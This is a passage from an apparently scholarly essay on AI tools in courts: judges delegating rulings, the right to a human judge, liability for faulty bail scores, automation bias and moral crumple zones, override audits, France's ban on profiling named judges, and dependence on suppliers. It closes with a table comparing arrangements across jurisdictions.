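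National reports that Justice David Masuhara of British Columbia asks lawyers to submit complete decisions and not just citations. Judges could hold themselves to the same standard. Like Judge Wingate's printouts, this would catch false sources, but it would not reveal that a judge had delegated a decision if the sources were real. When asked about the Quebec judgment, Masuhara said he would expect the chief justice of the court concerned to be involved. The chief justice may be the right person to handle a complaint about working methods, but examining how a colleague reached a particular result would come close to interfering with internal independence.

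The EU rules offer more ways to detect a breach. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. A log could show that a judge opened a draft at 10:02 and approved it at 10:04. But the Act provides that market surveillance must not affect the independence of judicial authorities or interfere with their judicial work, and data protection authorities have no power over courts acting in their judicial capacity. An inspector can therefore examine the tool but not the judgment. The best evidence of a breach may stay with the court that committed it, unless the parties or an appeal court can obtain the log.

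### A right to a human judge

Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur, argues that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal should include a right to a human judge. Her report also raises the risk of outside influence through a tool's design, which is a good reason for such a right. Whoever controls a program can change its decisions by updating it, and the program cannot refuse the way a judge can refuse an improper request. The parties are also entitled to a hearing, and it is hard to see how a system that only processes their words could have a duty to give them one.

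Quebec's guidelines and the English statement are instructions to judges, and a party gains nothing directly if a judge ignores them. A right to a human judge would belong to the party, who could invoke it on appeal. A violation would still be difficult to prove if a human judge had signed a decision that a machine had made.

UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2025) are broader, with fifteen principles for both court organisations and individual judges, including human oversight, auditability and the ability to contest decisions made with AI. Auditability is the most useful of these for finding breaches, because it would require courts to keep evidence that others can check. But the guidelines are not binding, and each country decides whether to adopt them.

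The main argument against an absolute right is that human courts also deny justice. A ruling that takes three years may be worthless to a tenant or a small business, and the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time as well as an independent tribunal. Sir Geoffrey Vos, then England's second most senior judge, said in a May 2026 speech that AI would deliver justice "more quickly and at more proportionate cost", as quoted in Inner Temple Library's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026). Legal Cheek reports that he also expects the public to accept decisions made by AI in time. Another argument is that human judges can be inconsistent, as Harris County's magistrates were.

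Delay in the courts is a strong argument for using AI, but mostly for tasks other than judging. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, reviewed England's criminal courts because justice there was increasingly "delayed and thus denied". According to Legal Cheek's *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge* (2026), he recommended AI for transcripts, translation, summaries and handling large volumes of evidence. He warned against predictive tools because of the risk of bias, and wanted AI only to augment human decisions. If most of the delay arises before the judge starts to decide, automating the decision would save little time.

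The argument that judges are inconsistent is harder to answer, since a single model applied everywhere would treat similar cases more alike than hundreds of judges do. But the model would also repeat any mistake in every courtroom, whereas different judges produce conflicting rulings that an appeal court can compare and correct.

A compromise would let people accept a machine's ruling in a small civil claim or demand a human judge if they disagreed with it. Some claimants would surely prefer an answer within a week. The choice would be free only if a human judge were available within a reasonable time. If the alternative is a two-year wait, a tenant who needs the deposit back to rent another flat will take the machine's answer whether or not they trust it. The human judge should also hear the claim before seeing the machine's ruling, or the judge may do little more than approve it.

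## Who answers for the decision: judge, court administration or supplier

Rules that reserve the decision to a human judge usually make that judge answer for it too. But a wrong decision may result from a clerk's data entry, a threshold that a court manager chose, or the supplier's software. Suppose a supplier updates a bail tool, and the new version wrongly counts old traffic fines as convictions. A defendant's label changes from moderate to high risk, a judge detains him, and 60 days pass before anyone finds the fault. This invented example helps show what each means of accountability can cover in the United States and in France.

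### What each remedy can reach

An appeal could get the man out of jail. The appeal court reads the judge's reasons and can reject a bare statement that he is high risk. But if the reasons mention the charge, the criminal record and the score, the court will probably see nothing wrong, because the fault is in software that nobody has put before it. Even when the appeal is about the tool, the judges may not get to examine it. Wisconsin's Supreme Court decided *Loomis* without learning how COMPAS weighs its factors.

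Judges are disciplined for misconduct, not honest mistakes. In the US federal courts, the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980 lets a chief judge dismiss a complaint that directly concerns the merits of a ruling. In France, the Conseil supérieur de la magistrature's *Rapport d'activité 2019* describes the council as the guarantor of judicial independence and lists its disciplinary decisions on judges. A serious and deliberate breach of an essential procedural guarantee can be a disciplinary offence there once a final court decision has established it. A judge who signed drafts without reading them might therefore face discipline in either country, but one who honestly believed a faulty score almost certainly would not.

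The man could not win damages from an American judge either. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge had approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised, without holding a hearing or notifying the girl. The US Supreme Court held that the judge was immune, because judges are liable for a judicial act only if they acted in the clear absence of all jurisdiction. The usual justification is that losing parties would otherwise sue constantly, and fear of being sued would influence judges' rulings.

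In the United States, judicial immunity does not cover administrative decisions. In *Forrester v. White* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a judge who dismissed a probation officer had acted as an administrator and could be sued. By that reasoning, a chief judge who chose a defective bail tool might have less protection than a judge who relied on it.

In France the man could not sue the judge directly either, but he could sue the State. Article L. 141-1 of the *Code de l'organisation judiciaire* (2024) requires the State to pay for damage caused by defective functioning of the justice system, normally only in cases of gross fault or denial of justice. In 2001 the Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, defined gross fault as a failing, shown by one event or a series of events, that reveals the justice system's inability to do its job. Because a series of events can qualify, the man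 could point to an untested update, a missing check and 60 days of delay without proving which official was most to blame. If a court later cleared him of the charge, a different rule would compensate him for the detention without proof of fault.

France can compensate someone harmed by the courts without finding that a judge did wrong. American law makes this much harder. When someone sues the federal government for negligence, the government can invoke the immunity of the judge whose act caused the harm, and the states have their own immunity rules.

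The supplier's contract is with the court, so the man usually cannot enforce it. The court can, but it has lost little money, and the contract may limit what the supplier owes. Product liability does not depend on a contract. June Rodgers sued on that basis in New Jersey after a man released before trial was accused of murdering her son days later. Her claim was against the foundation behind the PSA, the bail score tested in Dane County. A federal appeals court ruled against her in 2020, holding that the PSA was not a "product" because nobody distributed it commercially and it was not tangible property or anything similar. A court might decide the commercial point differently for a tool that a company sells, such as COMPAS.

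A new EU directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. But it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and 60 days in jail do not clearly fall under any of these.

Only procurement and audit can address faults in the tool itself. A court could require the supplier to rerun 500 old cases after every update. If labels changed while the defendants' records stayed the same, staff would find the traffic-fine fault before any judge saw a score. An audit can prevent the harm, but it does not compensate someone already detained.

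### The case for one responsible judge

The English judiciary and the highest courts of China and Colombia all make the judge responsible for the decision. One advantage is that the losing party knows who decided and can read that person's reasons. Another is that a judge who has to sign the ruling has a motive to check what the tool produced, and cannot excuse a bad decision by saying that the computer recommended it.

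Keeping responsibility with the judge also helps to keep other people out of the decision. People who must answer for a result want control over it, which is why a Chinese division head has reason to act on a deviation alert. A supplier that had to pay for wrong decisions would likewise want to influence them. It could expect claims from the victims of people whom judges released, but few from people detained needlessly, who could rarely prove that their detention was unnecessary. The cheapest way for the supplier to reduce its liability would therefore be to recommend more detention.

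But a judge can answer only for what they can find out. If the printout listed a conviction that was not in the criminal record, the judge in the example might have noticed it. Even a careful judge could not have found an error in how the software added up the points.

### Human oversight and the moral crumple zone

Requiring a person to check an algorithm's decisions may also be less effective than it appears. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, court rulings, manuals and guidance documents that call for such checks. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human input. After reviewing research on how people use algorithms, Green concludes that none of these approaches reliably protects anyone. People follow bad advice and reject good advice because they are poor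 at telling the two apart. Training does not eliminate automation bias, and an explanation can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong.

One reason to expect this, according to Green, is that governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, even though assessing a prediction can be harder than making one.

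Green also argues that oversight shifts blame away from the people who chose the tool. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition match that was plainly incorrect. Representatives of the three companies behind the system immediately blamed the human operators. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and said the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated more carefully, but Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they put the system into use.

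He makes a similar criticism of *Loomis*. The Wisconsin court had doubts about COMPAS's accuracy and fairness, and responded by telling judges to use discretion. He thinks it should have asked whether the tool was good enough to show to judges at all.

Later evidence on judges supports only part of this argument. The study of 62 bail judges, most of whom did worse than the score, supports it. In Dane County, however, judges imposed less needless cash bail than they would have by following the PSA's recommendations, so human judgment provided some protection from the tool. The argument about blame is stronger because it holds even where oversight works. A judge who catches nine of a tool's ten errors will still be blamed for the one missed, while the supplier may never have to explain why the tool made so many.

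*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person in this position to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person has limited control over an automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored problems with the plant's filters. News reports nevertheless blamed human error, and a presidential commission emphasised the operators' failures even though it also identified systemic problems.

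Elish opens with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The comparison with a judge is imperfect because a judge has far more authority than a plant operator, can ignore the tool in most of the systems described so far, and is immune from damages. Judges therefore face public criticism more than legal liability. The people around them have less protection. Judge Neals reported taking "appropriate action" after his intern used ChatGPT. The intern broke a rule and deserved some of the blame, but was not responsible for the chambers skipping its review.

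### Justifying a tool before courts use it

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a tool before anyone uses it. The agency would write a report showing that the tool crosses no "red line", meaning a use that is wrong however accurate the tool becomes. The report would also assess how much discretion the decision needs and how far the tool deserves trust. A tool deserves trust only if it has been rigorously tested on the task in question and its source code, training data and development are open to inspection.

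If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little discretion and the tool is trustworthy, the tool can do most of the deciding. In other cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may add the tool only if experiments show that it improves their decisions. These experiments would start with laypeople and move on to the professionals who will use the tool. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

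COMPAS would fail this test at sentencing, which requires a lot of discretion, because its formula is secret. The PSA is a closer case because its method is simpler and bail needs less discretion where the law lets judges consider only risk. Whether it passed would then depend on the experimental results. Dane County's judges did no better with the PSA than without it, so Green's standard would probably have kept the tool out of that court.

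But Dane County could learn this only by showing the PSA to judges in real cases. A laboratory experiment cannot reproduce a hearing at which someone may go to jail, so a strict ban on use before approval would exclude some of the best evidence. Courts would need an exception for limited, randomised trials.

Pennsylvania's experience shows a weakness of public approval. Hostile testimony led its sentencing commission to remove the most disputed features, but few judges read the label that resulted. Public review may well have stopped a worse tool, but it did not produce a useful one. It also matters to courts who approves a tool, because a legislature can approve one openly by statute, while approval by a justice ministry would let the executive choose what judges see.

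### When several people share responsibility

Holding everyone responsible, rather than only the judge, can leave nobody answerable. In the traffic-fine example, the supplier can say that the court installed the update without testing it. Court managers can say that they had paid for a working tool and that the judge was free to ignore it. The judge can say that a judge could not see the fault from the bench. All three may be telling the truth, and the man who spent 60 days in jail still has nobody to pursue.

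Sharing works better when each participant has a separate duty:

- The court administration answers for the accuracy of the data, for testing updates, and for telling people when a fault has affected them.
- The supplier answers for faults in the software and for disclosing every change to it.
- Whoever sets the threshold defends it in public.
- The judge answers for the use of private information, for the aim of the decision, for the reading of the law, and for errors that are visible in the file.

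Each duty is also enforceable only if someone can impose a consequence for breaching it. An appeal court can do this for the judge, and a public auditor could do it for the court administration. The supplier's contract could include financial penalties and a right to terminate.

The injured person should not have to work out whether the judge, the court administration or the supplier failed. The State could pay first and then recover the money from the supplier under the contract. French law already provides part of this, but its requirement of gross fault would exclude many ordinary mistakes. A lower standard for faults in software would cost the State more, giving it a reason to test the tools it buys.

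### Records of overrides

To divide responsibility in this way, a court needs to know how often judges depart from the tool, and why. Green recommends tracking overrides, for instance to check for racial disparities. Combining the same records across judges can also reveal errors in the tool that no single judge could detect. Suppose a tool assigns a 40% risk to people who offend 30% of the time. If a judge releases 20 of them, about six will offend, where the tool predicted eight. That count often varies by two through chance alone, so the judge cannot tell that the tool is wrong. If judges across the court system release 2,000, about 600 will offend, where the tool predicted 800. Chance would typically change that count by only about 20, so the error would be obvious.

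A list of overrides also shows which judges disagreed with the algorithm. A court president could use it when deciding promotions or assigning cases, and judges would soon learn that agreement is safer. This would threaten internal independence even if nobody ordered a judge to follow a recommendation.

The figures for individual judges would often be misleading too. Suppose 20 judges each receive 50 recommendations a year and all have the same tendency to override one in five. By chance, the highest rate among them would typically be around 30% and the lowest around 10%. A manager who saw one judge overriding three times as often as another would probably look for an explanation, although the difference was due to chance. The economists who studied the 62 bail judges had far more cases for each judge and still could not reliably identify the weaker ones.

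An aggregate audit avoids most of these problems. Courts would record each override and the reason for it, replace the judge's name with a code, and have analysts who have no say in promotions publish results for the court as a whole. The analysts could report, for example, that judges override the tool mainly because criminal records are out of date, which the court administration should fix. Individual judges could receive their own results in confidence.

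One drawback is that the average for the whole court may hide a judge who consistently overrides recommendations to release Black defendants. Another is that in a court with three judges, everyone will know whom the codes stand for. A disciplinary body should therefore be able to identify a judge when there is other evidence of misconduct, such as a bribery complaint or a pattern far too large to be chance. A high override rate alone should not be enough. Some unfair judges would escape notice under this rule, but supervisors who could inspect named records at any time would influence all judges, including the good ones.

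### France's ban on analysing named judges

France has used the criminal law to limit comparisons between judges. A 2019 reform required courts to publish their decisions online free of charge. Article L. 111-13 of the *Code de l'organisation judiciaire* now forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges or court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional practices, "real or supposed". The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The wording comes from an amendment that the governing party's deputies tabled in the Assemblée nationale.

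*France Bans Analytics of Judges’ Decisions*, a guide by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, says the ban was meant to limit forum shopping, in which litigants try to bring a case before a favourable judge. *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, a blog post by a participant in the debate, adds that an official study raised concerns about scores for individual judges and personal campaigns against them. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban in 2019, accepting that profiling could lead to pressure on judges. These are serious concerns about external independence. A website that ranked judges by how often they rejected asylum claims could expose all of them to threats, whatever the reasons for their rulings.

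But the ban also covers research that the public needs. The Harris County researchers, for example, had to know which magistrate made each ruling to compare magistrates' consistency. A French study built on judges' names would risk prosecution, even if it published no names, so it is legally risky for outsiders to show that a result depends on which judge is on duty. A study of how a tool changed decisions across a whole court would be much safer, because it does not need the judges' identities.

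The ban may also do little about pressure inside the courts. In French law, "reuse" normally means using public information for something other than the public task that produced it. A court president who studies a judge's record to manage the court might not be reusing it. If so, the law stops journalists and researchers from making comparisons that the judge's superior can still make. A better rule would ban the sale of profiles to litigants, permit research that uses codes in place of names, and limit how court managers may use such figures.

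Judges regard the ban as too weak for a different reason. It restricts how people use judges' names, but the names normally stay in published decisions unless disclosure would endanger someone's safety or privacy. In June 2025 the Union syndicale des magistrats (2025) and a union of court staff warned that generative AI was increasing the danger to their members' safety, privacy and independence. They have wanted courts to remove the names since before the 2019 law. Generative AI makes the ban harder to enforce, since anyone can now ask a chatbot to compare a folder of judgments. But removing every name would weaken accountability more than the ban does, because readers could no longer see who made the decision.

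### Dependence on a few suppliers

Rules about individual judges do not help if every judge depends on the same software. In a 2026 speech at the Inner Temple in London, Dame Victoria Sharp, president of the King's Bench Division of England's High Court, called this risk "system capture". According to Legal Futures' *Senior judge warns AI could compromise judicial independence*, she warned against relying on a small number of proprietary systems, "updated invisibly and controlled externally". She expected a gradual drift from standard prompts and summaries to standard risk scores and finally standard outcomes, rather than a dramatic takeover.

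Sharp described two ways a model could influence judges without anyone intending to interfere. A model designed for speed and settlement may give too little weight to a public hearing, and one that the government buys may reflect the government's priorities. A ministry could choose software that clears cases quickly, and judges would then see summaries that make most disputes look ready to settle.

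In her speech she warned about the future and did not identify a court where this had already happened, but some of the conditions exist. Colombia's Constitutional Court got different answers from ChatGPT about a year after the original ruling, and Shanghai's high court developed its criminal case system with a single company. A judge's formal freedom to reject a tool is also worth less once the court has cut staff on the assumption that everyone will use it.

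Using several suppliers would help only if their products are really different, since three court tools built on the same language model may share its errors. More useful safeguards would be contract terms that let the court test each update before it takes effect, keep the old version while appeals are pending, give independent experts access, and take its data to another supplier. A court that could not realistically switch suppliers would still be in a weak position to enforce these terms.

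Dependence on a supplier also creates a conflict of interest. Gentile (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*, points out that courts both use AI and regulate it, because they decide legal disputes about it. A court that relies on one company's system every day may have to hear a claim that the system is defective. A ruling against the company could disrupt thousands of the court's own cases. The judges might still decide fairly, but the claimant would have reason to doubt it.

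### The arrangements compared

The table shows how the arrangements in the earlier cases divide these tasks. The last column lists who has to answer for an error in practice, which is not always the one who caused it.

| Arrangement | What a judge must do on disagreeing | Who sees the disagreement | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, sentencing score | Nothing in writing to refuse diversion; written reasons to divert someone above the threshold | The sentencing commission, through its records | The judge, on appeal and when the legislature considers reappointment |
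| Pennsylvania, "Additional Information" label | Nothing | Nobody, since the file shows only that no report was ordered | The judge for the sentence; the commission for the label |
| Wisconsin, COMPAS | Nothing to reject the score; independent reasons for the sentence when using it | The parties and the appeal court, if the judge mentions it | The judge, on appeal; the supplier may keep its formula secret |
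| Kentucky, bail recommendation | Say a few words to the pretrial officer; written reasons for some refusals | The pretrial officer | The judge; the legislature for the threshold |
| Dane County, PSA | Little or nothing | Researchers who compare the records | The judge |
| Chinese courts with deviation alerts | In some courts, justify the draft to court leadership before issuing it | The judge's superiors, but usually not the parties | The judge, for life |
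| Colombia, T-323 | No special duty; disclose and verify any AI use | The parties, if the judge describes it | The judge |
| New Jersey and Mississippi, chatbot drafts | No known rule | Nobody, unless the judge compares the draft with a view of their own | The judge in public; staff inside chambers |
| Quebec guidelines | Nothing; an optional checklist suggests keeping a record of the judge's own analysis | Only the judge | The judge, on appeal |
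| England and Wales | Withhold approval from the output | Only the judge, unless someone raises a concern | The judge, personally |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Disregard or reverse the output; no rule on giving reasons for doing so | Whoever can obtain the system's logs | The judge for the ruling; the provider and the court for their duties over the tool |
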